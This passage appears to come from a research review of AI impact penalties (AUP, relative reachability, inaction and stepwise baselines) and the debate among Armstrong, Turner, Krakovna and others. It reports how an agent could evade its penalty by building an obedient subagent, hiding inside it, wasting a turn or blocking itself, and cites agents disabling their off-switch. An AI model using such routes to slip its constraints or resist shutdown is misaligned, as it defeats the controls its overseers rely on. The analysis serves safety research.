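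An obedient subagent lets the agent avoid a penalty on losses of ability. If the subagent stays close enough and will go to the red button whenever the agent orders it to, the agent keeps its ability to reach that button even without legs. It can then send the subagent to the blue button and never order it to the red one. This satisfies the purpose of the penalty as well as its formal definition, because the agent and the subagent together can still do what the agent could do at the start. So an agent does best with a subagent it controls when losses are penalized, but with one it doesn't control when gains are.

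### Which penalties survive

Armstrong proves that this pattern isn't a peculiarity of the maps. For one auxiliary goal at one moment, let

- X be the auxiliary reward that the agent and the subagent will get from what they are really going to do,
- V be the most that the agent could get, given how the subagent will respond to it,
- W be the most that the two could get if both of them tried, and
- B be the value in the inaction baseline.

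The agent could always do what it is really going to do, so V is at least X. The pair could always behave in the way that gives V, so W is at least V:

X ≤ V ≤ W

AUP and relative reachability calculate only V. If the penalty counts losses, it is max(B − V, 0). Since W is at least V,

max(B − W, 0) ≤ max(B − V, 0)

so an agent that keeps its own penalty low also keeps the pair from losing much ability. If the penalty counts gains, it is max(V − B, 0), and W can be far higher than V. When the subagent stands next to the red button, B and V are both 0.66. W is 0.95, since the subagent could press the button on the next turn, but the penalty is zero. All that the penalty limits is X, because

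max(X − B, 0) ≤ max(V − B, 0)

The inequalities hold for any number of auxiliary goals and in any world, not only gridworlds. They don't show whether an agent would manage to build a suitable subagent.

Armstrong's results for three well-known penalties are as follows. "Escapes" means that a subagent neutralizes the penalty.

| Penalty | What it counts | Can the agent build a subagent cheaply? | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
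|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in outcomes | Yes | Escapes | Doesn't escape |
| Relative reachability | Losses of ability | Yes | Escapes | Doesn't escape |
| AUP | Gains and losses of ability | Probably | Escapes | Mostly escapes |

The stepwise column applies when there are no rollouts, or when the rollouts use a policy other than the no-op. With no-op rollouts, the inaction column applies from the moment the agent builds the subagent. The "yes" for relative reachability depends on state descriptions leaving out details of the agent and its subagents. Otherwise, the assembled robot might itself count as a change.

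Relative reachability with the inaction baseline therefore handles indirect harm well. If a subagent smashes a vase that neither robot can repair, the agent can no longer reach states with an intact vase, so it is penalized as if it had smashed the vase itself. The drawback of this baseline is the offsetting that Krakovna and colleagues found in the Vase world.

AUP fares worse. It is meant to stop an agent from becoming too powerful, but a subagent mostly neutralizes that half of the penalty and leaves the half that stops the agent from becoming too weak. Armstrong remarks that the opposite result would have been better for low impact.

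Whether a subagent can get around the penalty depends on whether the penalty counts gains or losses in ability, and either kind can be used with either measure of ability. Under the inaction baseline, an AUP penalty on losses alone would still work if the agent built a subagent. But Turner and colleagues had a strong reason to count gains, because their agent disabled its off-switch when the penalty counted only losses. Counting gains made the agent accept shutdown, but a subagent can get around that part of the penalty.

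### How far this applies to capable agents

The real AUP penalty counts both gains and losses, so a subagent has to hold V exactly at B to reduce the penalty to zero. Armstrong compares this to someone whose auxiliary goal is the amount of cash in their pocket. They can keep the amount low by spending it, and keep a bank card so they can always get more.

Suppose the agent in the gridworld starts 8 steps from the red button, and only the subagent can move. The subagent must stay close enough to reach the button within 8 turns if the agent orders it to, or the agent has lost ability. It must also take at least 8 turns to get there, dawdling if necessary, or the agent has gained ability.

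With many auxiliary goals, the subagent has to meet one such condition for each goal. Armstrong's general construction requires that, for every goal, the subagent can respond in one way that leaves the agent worse off than in the baseline and in another that leaves it better off. Some response in between then gives exactly the baseline value. For example, if the two responses would make a goal worth 0.2 and 0.9, and the baseline value is 0.66, the subagent can commit to the helpful response with a probability of about 66%. Being unhelpful is easy if the agent gives the subagent power over it. A powerful subagent could probably also be helpful enough, though Armstrong concedes that this depends on the goal.

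In the extreme case, the agent sits in a box inside its own subagent. The subagent has promised to obey any order from the box in certain circumstances, but those circumstances never arise and the agent never speaks. The agent can give the subagent its own total reward, penalty included, because the penalty still refers to the agent in the box. The result is much the same AI as before, but with fewer restrictions.

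We can only guess how likely a real agent is to get this far. Armstrong thinks a very capable agent could do it because a human has already found ways to do it in simple cases, such an agent would have far more actions to choose from, and nobody has proved it impossible. Building a subagent only has to give a better balance of reward and penalty than the agent's other plans. Some penalty can remain, because designers set λ low enough for the agent to do something useful, and almost anything useful incurs some penalty. Armstrong also suggests that an agent might need an intelligent subagent to keep its penalty as low as possible, since few ordinary actions can adjust so many values so precisely.

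The weak point of the plan is still the construction work. Assembling the robot incurs no penalty in the gridworld because the only auxiliary goal is to reach a button, and the value of that goal doesn't depend on where the spare parts are. The 2019 experiments used goals that gave a random reward to every state. If a state includes the positions of the parts, moving a single part changes which rewards the agent can reach, and a half-built subagent can't yet compensate. The agent would therefore probably incur some penalty during construction. It might incur only a few small, one-time penalties and gain an almost unrestricted subagent, or the penalties might be large enough to make the plan unattractive. Which happens depends on the auxiliary goals, λ and the number of construction steps, and Armstrong's examples aren't enough to tell.

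## 2020: replies to the subagent argument and the general problem behind it

Turner answered the subagent argument in 2020 by changing the auxiliary goal. He accepted that a clever enough agent could escape the usual AUP penalty. For example, if survival were the only auxiliary goal, the agent could build a machine that would limit its chance of survival to the original level if it ever pursued survival for its own sake.

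Turner's remedy was to use the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary goal. He relied on a conjecture that goals different from ours tend to end in catastrophe because the best way to pursue them is to gain power. Power helps an agent achieve its own goal, so an agent that loses reward whenever it becomes better able to achieve that goal should have no reason to seek power. A subagent that kept this penalty low would also keep the agent from getting better at its task, so Turner asked why the agent would build one.

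### Correcting the formula

Let V(s) be the most task reward that the agent could collect from state s if there were no penalty, and let Q(s, a) be the most it could collect if it took action a first. Turner began with the standard AUP penalty for this one goal:

λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| / Q(s, no-op)

A penalty can only lower the agent's total reward, so the total it can attain from any state is at most V(s). Turner concluded that keeping V(s) from rising much also keeps the agent from becoming much better at earning reward after the penalty is subtracted.

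This first version penalizes the agent for doing its job, because Q(s, a) includes the action's immediate reward. Turner therefore left that reward out and compared only V(s′), the value of the state after the action, with V(s″), the value of the state after a no-op. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the agent can then take any reward it can reach in one step, so this change is safe only if greedily taking immediate rewards is safe.

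The denominator was also a problem, because it makes the penalty smaller as the agent becomes more powerful. Turner thought the penalty should grow instead. An agent might get from 50% to 90% of the best possible result by being useful and taking simple security precautions, but getting from 90% to 99% probably means taking power away from people. He divided instead by what the agent gives up if it does nothing for one step, V(s) − Q(s, no-op). If V is 100 after some action and 99.9 after a no-op, the old scaling gives a penalty of about λ/1000, and the new one gives about λ.

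Turner's last correction was to count only increases. A cautious plan often lowers the most that the agent could achieve, and so does using up a reward that is available only once. The final penalty is

λ · max(V(s′) − V(s″), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

with expected values where chance plays a part. If the denominator is zero because doing nothing is the best option, the agent does nothing.

Turner reported one small test of the new penalty, on the Correction gridworld from the 2019 experiments. In those experiments, the model-free AUP agent disabled its off-switch for any λ up to 1. With the new penalty, the agent resisted shutdown only for λ up to 0.125.

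This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a λ that makes an agent accept shutdown may also stop it from crossing an empty room. In a world with no off-switch, where an agent walks straight to a goal that gives 1 point once, V is γ^(d−1) at d steps from the goal. For a step forward, the penalty's numerator is γ^(d−2) − γ^(d−1) and its denominator is γ^(d−1) − γ^d, so the penalty is λ/γ, or just over λ, at any distance. Only the last step has no penalty, because it uses up the reward. With γ = 0.996 and a goal nine steps away, the agent stays where it is once λ is above about 0.12. Correction can't reveal this problem, since finishing the task there always means disabling the switch.

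The formula should do better in the situation Turner had in mind, where the best plan for the task is to take over the world. Ordinary work brings the agent hardly any closer to a takeover than waiting does, so it incurs almost no penalty, while each step of the takeover incurs a penalty of about λ.

Turner also addressed the worry that lowering λ could turn an idle agent straight into a dangerous one. Suppose task reward runs from 0 to 1, a catastrophic plan has an impact of 10, and a reasonable plan has an impact of 1 and earns 0.3. The reasonable plan beats doing nothing once λ is below 0.3, but the catastrophic plan does so only if λ is below 0.1. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in small steps will therefore reach the reasonable plan first. This requires a penalty that gives catastrophes ten times the impact of useful work, which Turner hoped his formula did but had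 not shown.

### A turn wasted on purpose

A commenter called Ofer found a way for a subagent to escape even this version, and Armstrong spelled it out. Suppose the subagent takes ten turns to build and then needs five more to earn the reward. The agent gives it this program:

- If you are ready after ten turns, hold the agent back for one turn, then do the task.
- If you are ready after eleven turns, do the task immediately.

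At each stage of construction, the agent can carry on or pause. If it carries on, the subagent is ready after turn 10, does nothing on turn 11 and earns the reward on turn 16. If it pauses once, the subagent is ready after turn 11 and also earns the reward on turn 16. The two options have the same value, so building incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline. The plan delays the reward by one turn, which reduces its discounted value by 0.4% at γ = 0.996.

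Armstrong assumes that building the subagent is close to the best plan. It can't be exactly the best plan, because pausing would then be just as good, the denominator would be zero, and Turner's rule would have the agent do nothing. Turner's inequality still holds in this example, but it doesn't help, because V(s) was high from the beginning. The agent could always have built the subagent, so it can do very well without raising V(s).

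Turner treated the counterexample as a fault in how the formula measures inaction, and expected to find a repair. Critics had often told him that some problem doomed AUP, and each time the problem had turned out to be a design choice he could change. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, by which the chance that the next case goes the same way as the previous n is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five repaired problems, that would be 6/7. But the rule doesn't account for some problems being harder than others, and this one had survived every other correction. Turner granted that this was evidence of a harder problem, though not strong evidence.

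Armstrong drew the opposite lesson from his long history of building impact measures and trying to break them. He felt that they all failed for the same reason, which he couldn't put into words. He hoped that AUP could work for a superintelligent agent but expected that it wouldn't. He was surprised that AUP's penalty on losing power had held up against subagents, and he counted this in its favour.

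Turner later added a warning to his proposal that it is a misconception to think reward functions specify an agent's goals. He now thinks reward shapes what a network learns, much as a learning rate does. If he is right, both the subagent argument and his reply to it are weaker, because they assume an agent that plans to maximize its total reward.

### Objections to using the agent's own goal

Krakovna thought Turner had given up the random auxiliary goals that made AUP useful. Such goals have a fair chance of covering the things people care about. The task reward usually leaves those things out, which is why a side-effect penalty is needed in the first place.

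She illustrated this with an AI that earns reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks makes it better at designing viruses, so reading incurs a penalty. If it accidentally lets one of its viruses escape and this later causes a pandemic, its ability to design viruses may not change, in which case this delayed and indirect harm incurs no penalty.

Turner replied that he was trying to stop superintelligent agents from seeking power. He thought that as long as people had power over such an agent, it would avoid breaking vases anyway, because it would know that breaking them would get it into trouble. He also argued that a method can't prevent both power-seeking and smaller side effects if it can't prevent power-seeking. Krakovna answered that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world, so an AI could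 cause them without seeking power. Her examples seem to me decisive against using this penalty alone, though a designer could still combine it with another.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, doubted that the task reward is a good measure of power. Random auxiliary goals work fairly well because the agent isn't pursuing them, so how well it could achieve them shifts as its power changes. But a perfect planner in a world without chance knows from the start how much task reward it can collect, so its estimate never changes. Shah thought the new penalty amounted to telling the agent to pursue its goal, but not in the long term. He preferred two simpler ways to limit an agent, satisficing, in which it settles for a result that is good enough, and quantilization, in which it picks at random from among the better actions.

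Turner tried to explain the idea with a factory manager who is told to make a lot of paperclips this month and will be fired for increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager may repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or switch to better steel. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them. He later conceded to Krakovna that Shah and others had made good arguments that his equations don't work as well as he would like.

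Krakovna also thought the agent would probably either do nothing or simply maximize its reward, depending on λ, which matches the arithmetic for the empty room. She proposed a test world with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, does so while taking over the world, or does nothing. To pass, the agent would have to choose the first outcome for some value of λ, rather than only switch between the other two as λ changes.

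She expected the new penalty to do badly in SafeLife, a set of large simulated worlds where patterns of living cells grow and die by themselves. Turner agreed, since the agent there has nobody to gain power over. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) got good results in SafeLife with a random auxiliary goal. At a reviewer's suggestion, they also tried the task reward as the auxiliary goal, and told the reviewers that this agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as one with no penalty.

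### A robot that blocks its own way

Armstrong came to see subagents as one case of a more general problem. AUP's penalty depends on what the agent could do, so an agent can lower it by restricting what it will be able to do later. A subagent can impose such a restriction by promising to get in the agent's way, but the agent may not need a subagent.

In July 2020, Armstrong gave an example with a single robot. As in his earlier gridworld, a blue button gives the task reward and a red button gives the only auxiliary reward. The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one. A detour takes 46 steps but stays at least seven steps from the red button.

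Let γ be 0.95 and let each button pay 1 point. The direct route is worth 0.95^8, or 0.66, and the detour only 0.09. With a stepwise baseline, each step on the direct route incurs a penalty for the change in how soon the robot could reach the red button. Most of the terms cancel when we add them up:

2 · (0.95^3 − 0.95^7) = 0.32

Now suppose that the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 14 turns, without using up a turn. It has to move south to step onto the red button, so the best it could do for the auxiliary goal is to wait beside the button and step onto it on turn 15. Blocking the move incurs a single penalty:

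0.95^7 − 0.95^15 = 0.24

After that, the robot incurs no penalty for walking to the blue button, because nothing it does on the way changes the fact that it can't press the red button before turn 15. With λ = 2.5, a robot that couldn't block itself would lose more than it gained on the direct route, so it wouldn't take it. A robot that can block itself walks that same route past the red button, presses the blue button and comes out 0.08 points ahead, even though blocking itself has made the world no safer.

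The starting-state and inaction baselines have the same weakness. In both, the red button stays seven steps away. The penalties along the direct route add up to 0.62 before multiplying by λ, and a restriction that always kept the red button exactly seven steps away would remove all of them.

Armstrong calls this behaviour inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent would give up some reward now to limit its own choices later. With λ = 2, the robot would give up as much as 0.17 points for the ability to block itself. Others can exploit this by taking reward from the agent in exchange for restrictions whose only benefit to it is a lower penalty.

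Armstrong's robot gives up the ability to go south to the red button only because the penalty counts what it could have done. It never had an incentive to go there, whereas people usually bind themselves to prevent something they expect to want later, as Odysseus did before he heard the sirens. Turner remarked that such self-restriction can sometimes be useful. An agent might keep its penalty low by becoming good at one narrow thing instead of gaining power in general, which is what the designer wants.

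### Moving the restriction into the state

Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, considered whether the inconsistency comes from the stepwise baseline resetting every turn or from the penalty's search over everything the agent could do. He concluded that it comes from the search. Without the search, the penalty depends only on the states that actually occur and on a baseline that the agent's available moves don't affect. It is then an ordinary reward function, so the agent has nothing to gain by limiting its own choices. A penalty on changes in outcomes, such as twenty billion questions, is of this kind.

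But the result depends on how we describe the restriction. We can say that the robot has lost the action "go south", or that it still has the action but is in a special state where going south has the same effect as a no-op. The robot behaves identically under both descriptions. Under the second, its set of actions never changes, so it is technically consistent over time. It lowers its penalty by moving into the special state.

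Shah made the same point when he summarized Armstrong's example for his newsletter. AUP gives an ordinary reward function as long as the state includes everything that affects the penalty. The inconsistency appears because the model of the world leaves out the restriction that Armstrong's robot places on itself. If the designer adds the restriction to the model, the state must record whether the robot has blocked itself, and the reward depends on that record. This removes the inconsistency, but the agent still gains by restricting itself.

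A commenter on *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* suggested that it matters who calculates the penalty. An outside system could calculate it as if the robot had never restricted itself, so the robot would gain nothing by blocking its own moves. But if the system adjusted to restrictions that the robot reported, the robot could promise to follow the lowest-penalty policy that achieves its goals. If the system adjusted to that promise, it would stop counting the dangerous things the robot could do.

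Ignoring the restrictions an agent places on itself would work for a setting in its software. It works less well for physical changes, since a robot that breaks its own legs really has lost abilities, and a penalty on losses is supposed to count that. It is also unclear how the system would treat a subagent that has promised to obstruct the agent. To ignore the promise, the system would have to classify the subagent as a self-imposed restriction, not just as part of the world.

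### Who broke the vase

People also disagreed about whether a penalty needs that kind of knowledge. A commenter on Armstrong's fullest account of the subagent argument said the loophole exists because AUP doesn't distinguish people from subagents. As an analogy, the commenter described a couple, Alice and Bob, whose son Carl walks around and breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on Carl's age and many other things, and people use a complicated set of rules to decide such cases. The commenter expected that a penalty would need similar knowledge of its surroundings to be robust outside simple worlds.

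The dilemma between clinginess and scapegoating supports this view, because a penalty that can't distinguish an agent's own program from a visitor in the kitchen has to treat them alike. The commenter considered removing AUP's comparison with a no-op as a simple fix, but thought the agent would then try to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

Turner called responsibility a red herring. AUP measures how the agent's abilities change, whoever caused the change, so the designer doesn't have to specify when a parent is responsible for a child's actions or an agent for its program's. A long enough no-op rollout also includes what a program will do, without the designer having to classify the program.

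Another commenter tried to show that a penalty can apply to building a subagent without a definition of "subagent". The designer adds an auxiliary goal that gives reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent exists. If the agent waits, it stays in that state and gets no reward under this goal, but building a subagent changes the state and earns the reward, so the penalty applies. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong objected that this requires the designer to identify subagents in general, which he felt was impossible. The commenter answered that the designer only has to recognize the starting state.

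The commenter seems right about that, but the method works only if nothing besides the agent changes the world. If a clock ticks or a person walks past, the world leaves its starting state anyway, and the goal gives its reward whether or not the agent builds anything. Armstrong also pointed out that the penalty for building a subagent has to be larger than the penalty the agent would incur by working without one.

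Each side is right about a different kind of penalty. A penalty on changes in outcomes doesn't need a definition of a subagent, but to penalize gains in power, the designer needs to know which other systems to include.

Turner also cited experiments to argue that simple measures already scale to complex environments. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues reduced side effects with a single auxiliary goal that contained no information about which cells mattered or who was responsible for them. Disturbances in SafeLife spread from cell to cell long after the agent has moved on, so the results are relevant evidence about delayed harm. But the experiments did not test whether an agent would build something to get around its penalty.

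## July 2020 to 2022: when an agent should undo what it has set in motion

The stepwise inaction baseline also has a fault unrelated to subagents. Krakovna, writing as Vika, pointed out in July 2020 that some tasks require an action that will cause harm unless the agent later prevents it. With inaction rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for this harm when it takes the action, and then has no reason to prevent the harm.

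### The open door

Krakovna's first example is an agent that has to go to the store. To leave the house, it must open the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. We want the agent to close the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, its choices work out like this:

1. Before opening the door, the agent compares two predictions. If it opens the door and then does nothing, the vase breaks. If it does nothing at all, the door stays shut and the vase survives. Opening the door therefore incurs the penalty for a broken vase.
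2. Once outside, the agent can simply walk on. The vase breaks if it does, but the vase also breaks in the baseline, where the agent stands outside the open door and does nothing. Walking on incurs no penalty.
3. The agent could close the door instead and save the vase. This takes time, and it doesn't cancel the penalty from the first step.

Suppose the broken vase counts as a deviation of 0.5, λ is 10, and closing the door costs 1 point in lost time. If we ignore discounting and look only at the vase, the agent loses the following number of points:

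| | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 5 | 5 at every step once the vase is broken |
| Close the door | 6 | 1 |

These figures are for a measure that counts only losses. Under the stepwise baseline, a measure that counts all changes would penalize closing the door by a further 5 points, because the agent prevents a breakage that would have happened by default.

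No value of λ makes the agent close the door. If the trip is worth 10 points, the agent gets 10 − 0.5λ for leaving the door open and 9 − 0.5λ for closing it, so leaving it open always scores higher. When λ is above 20, the agent stays at home. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a house where nobody opened the door, and the agent then closes it whenever λ is above 2.

### The red light

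In the second example, an agent drives along a straight road from A to B and earns a reward at B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed even if the agent takes a no-op. The road has a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing.

| The agent's choice | What follows if it then does nothing | What follows from a no-op instead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at A | The car hits the pedestrian | The car stays at A | Large |
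| Keep going at the light | The car hits the pedestrian | The car hits the pedestrian | None |
| Brake at the light | The pedestrian crosses safely | The car hits the pedestrian | None if only losses count, large if all changes count |

The agent incurs the penalty for the pedestrian's death when it pulls away from A, whether or not it later stops. Braking would delay the reward and earn nothing, because the penalty can't go below zero, so the agent runs the red light. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world where the car never leaves A and the pedestrian lives, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

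The example of the agent driving on a winding road showed that a no-op can be dangerous. Here the no-op is dangerous only because of what the agent did one step earlier, but a baseline that restarts at every step treats that danger as part of the environment.

In the comments, Armstrong argued from the example that a penalty requires some understanding of meaning, because killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna disagreed. She wanted the baseline to give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it had set up, and the deviation measure to count the pedestrian for more than the pigeon, since a death removes more options. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, asked whether such a measure could settle a choice between running over one person, some pigeons or some cats. Krakovna granted that designers probably can't avoid relying on an understanding of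 meaning altogether, but thought an agent might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world.

Turner also pointed out a limitation of AUP that matters for harm done through others. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so a vase breaking on the other side of the planet would never change the auxiliary values.

### Good and bad offsetting

The stepwise baseline starts each new comparison from the world as the agent has left it. This stops the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, but it also gives the agent no incentive to close the door. Any baseline that removes all offsetting has this problem, because some offsetting, such as closing the door, is useful.

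Krakovna distinguishes the two kinds by their relation to the task. The designer wants the vase off the belt so that it stays whole, and putting it back would defeat the purpose. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should close it again. On AXRP, she said that a test case by the host, Daniel Filan, has the same structure as the door. In it, an agent builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution, and the designers want the agent to clean up the pollution but leave the plant running. A comparison of two worlds shows that the plant and the pollution are both new, but not which of them the designers wanted.

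The stepwise penalty could also be made refundable. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty of this kind, which Charlie Griffin and colleagues proposed in 2022. If d_t is the deviation from the baseline at step t, the penalty for the next action is

γ · d_(t+1) − d_t

This is negative when the agent brings the world back towards the baseline, so closing the door offsets the penalty for opening it. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted penalties cancel except for γ^T · d_T, which depends only on the final state.

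A refund would make the agent close the door if the vase would otherwise break before the episode ends. Anything that breaks afterwards incurs no penalty, unless the designer adds a rollout at the end. With the inaction baseline, the agent can still get a refund by putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

### Krakovna's ways out

Krakovna prefers to return to the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and use the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. She would reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, instead of once on completion. In the belt example, the agent would earn 1 point for each step with an intact vase. With discounted relative reachability, the penalty for keeping the vase whole is λ(1 − γ) per step, so at γ = 0.99 the agent leaves the vase intact as long as λ is below 100.

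She thinks this division of labour is fair because a task reward should specify what to do, even if it can't specify everything to avoid. This is easy for a vase but hard for a cancer cure, as Filan had objected.

If the designer can't write such a reward, they could instead restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the comparison world has the vase on the floor, so putting it back would be a new deviation. This also works in the door example, because the agent earns its reward at the store, and until then the comparison world has the door closed.

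This hybrid requires rewards to be rare. If the designer adds a small reward for progress, such as leaving the house, the baseline restarts with the door open and the agent again has no reason to close it. Krakovna would also add rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch effects still to come. But the original problem can then return after each reward. Suppose the agent earns its reward when the power plant starts up, and the pollution builds up later. At the restart, the rollout penalizes the agent for the expected pollution, which is part of the baseline from then on. On AXRP, Krakovna called restarting the baseline "a bit hacky".

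The inaction baseline also requires the agent to know how many steps have passed, since it compares the world now with the world after the same number of no-ops. Standard learning methods assume that reward depends only on the current state and action. Krakovna proposed two versions that don't need to keep track of time:

- Pick one state at random from the predicted course of events without the agent, and use it as the baseline throughout. This could bring back some interference, because if that state comes from before the person eats the sushi, the meal counts as a deviation.
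- Calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing what the agent's whole policy would lead to with what inaction would lead to. In practice, the designer could choose a random number of steps, run both policies for that long and compare the results. This requires a model of everything the agent might do, whereas an inaction rollout only needs to predict no-ops.

When an agent works for years, the world in which it never acted becomes less and less like the real one, and Krakovna doubted on the podcast that the imagined world would remain a relevant comparison. She thought there might be no elegant baseline, and that designers might have to pick one that is not too bad in practice.

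Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a fixed period and compares it with doing nothing for that period. If the period covers both opening and closing the door, the agent has a reason to close it. It has no reason to demolish a bridge it built in an earlier period, when people may already depend on it. But it could still put a rescued vase back within the same period, and the comparison misses harm after the period ends.

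Turner suggested keeping the stepwise baseline but replacing the no-op with a simpler trained policy that acts as an agent normally would. At the red light, a simple driving policy would brake, so running the light would incur a penalty. If the rollouts used the same policy, pulling away from A would incur no penalty. This approach would require first training a policy that stops at red lights.

In 2025, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still used the stepwise baseline, because it doesn't penalize one action several times and never penalizes inaction. Those two properties are also why the agent leaves the door open.

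### Three objections and a causal test

Lindner and colleagues agreed that some offsetting is good, but raised three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is done.

First, such states can contain side effects of their own. If the reward for a running power plant is large enough to stop the agent from dismantling it, it may also be large enough to make the plant's pollution worthwhile. Second, many tasks are never completed. An agent that sorts parcels all day, for example, earns reward as it goes. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

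The third objection seems the most serious, because researchers wanted these penalties partly to make agents accept shutdown. A penalty on all changes could counteract the incentive, but only if it outweighed the larger reward.

Lindner and colleagues propose using cause and effect to separate good offsetting from bad. They assume a task with a definite goal state and a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. They treat everything the goal state causes as a consequence of the task, which the agent should not undo, but it may undo anything else.

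This test gives the right answer in both of Krakovna's main examples. Taking the vase off the belt causes it to stay whole, so the agent may not undo that effect. The vase at home breaks because the door is open, not because the agent is at the store. The agent opened the door on the way to its goal, so it may close the door.

The power plant is a harder case because, if the goal is a running plant, the goal state causes the pollution, and under the test, the agent should not clean it up. Taylor and colleagues had met the same difficulty in 2016 with the badly built house that collapses after the agent has finished. Causal structure can separate the means of a task from its results, but some results are unwanted, and those often come late. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a definite goal state as an open problem.

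They also criticize inaction rollouts, in which the agent does nothing after its next action. In such a rollout, any action that is safe only because of a later one looks dangerous, such as opening a door that the agent plans to close. They suggest using the agent's current policy in the rollout instead.

In the door example, the agent would then be penalized for opening the door only if its policy leaves it open. This is the right incentive as long as the agent follows its policy. But an agent that replans at every step can save a point once it is outside by walking on without closing the door. It has already avoided the penalty for opening the door, and if the baseline still assumes inaction, that baseline now includes the broken vase. The designer would have to train or bind the agent to follow the policy that the rollout assumed.

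### Keeping later tasks possible

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a measure of side effects from the reason people care about them. In their view, breaking a vase matters only because someone may later want to use it, for example to put flowers in it.

They therefore imagine that the agent will get a second, unknown task in the same world, starting from wherever the first one ends. Each possible second task is to reach one particular state, which pays 1 point, and all states are equally likely. The agent receives an extra reward for being able to do these tasks:

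extra reward(s) = λ · D(s) · average over all tasks i of γ^(N_i(s))

N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal of task i from state s. If it can't get there, the task contributes zero. D(s) is the chance that the first task ends at this point, which is 1 in a final state and 1 − γ otherwise. Here λ weights a reward instead of a penalty, but it plays the same role. This version is for worlds without randomness; in worlds with it, γ^(N_i(s)) is replaced by its expected value.

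On its own, this reward makes the agent interfere. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a two-state world in which the default action leads irreversibly from the first state to the second. The agent does better by staying in the first state unless the task of reaching the second is more than 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the task of being in the first. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 100 times as likely. In the Sushi world, the agent would take the dish away because a future task might need it.

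To prevent this, they add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. For each possible second task, both agents set out for the goal, ours from the actual state s and the reference agent from the baseline state s′. Whichever arrives first has to wait, and our agent gets the reward only when both are there. In a world without randomness, each task is therefore worth

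γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))

If the person has eaten the sushi in the baseline, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it. Our agent gets nothing for that task either way, so it has no reason to save the sushi. If our agent breaks a vase that is whole in the baseline, it loses the reward for every task that needs the vase. It earns no bonus for completing a task faster than the reference agent. In worlds without randomness, these incentives match those of relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

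Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a world without randomness and with no task reward, no policy can then do better than the baseline policy. The longer of the two waiting times is never shorter than the reference agent's, so each task is worth at most γ^(N_i(s′)) at each step. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets exactly this amount.

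On AXRP, Filan noted that the result identifies the best policy for an agent with no task but doesn't rank the other policies. An agent with a task will choose one of those others, and the proof doesn't rule out that the chosen policy interferes. Krakovna agreed that her definition of interference was not the final answer.

### What the future-task experiments tested

The experiments used four kinds of gridworld. Sushi and Box were much as before. In the Vase world, the vase now stood on the shortest path to a goal instead of riding on a belt. In Soko-coin, the agent had to collect two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in the way, and could reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where they got stuck.

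Krakovna and colleagues compared an exact calculation with an estimate from a small neural network, which can handle larger worlds. They gave each agent the highest λ at which it still completed its task or, with the network, earned at least 90% of the task reward. The table gives the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (in the other worlds) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training.

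| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Network estimate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Network estimate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

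The baseline mattered only in Sushi, the only world where something moves without the agent. With the baseline, the exact method avoided every fault wherever it could run. The network reduced side effects by about two thirds or more, but it still left about one box stuck per episode when there were three.

The NeurIPS reviewers were at first concerned that Krakovna and colleagues had tested only gridworlds with simple rewards and no randomness, but the reply satisfied them. For delayed harm, the bigger gap is that none of the gridworlds contains a delayed side effect. The recommendation to compare with inaction from the start of the episode rests on the door example, which is an argument rather than an experiment.

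The method also handles delayed harm only if it arrives before the first task ends. Like AUP without rollouts, it counts almost no loss for a vase still on a moving belt at that point, because an agent that needed the vase could grab it in time. The same is true of the program that deletes a folder next week, since an agent that needed the files could use them today.

### When the true goal comes later

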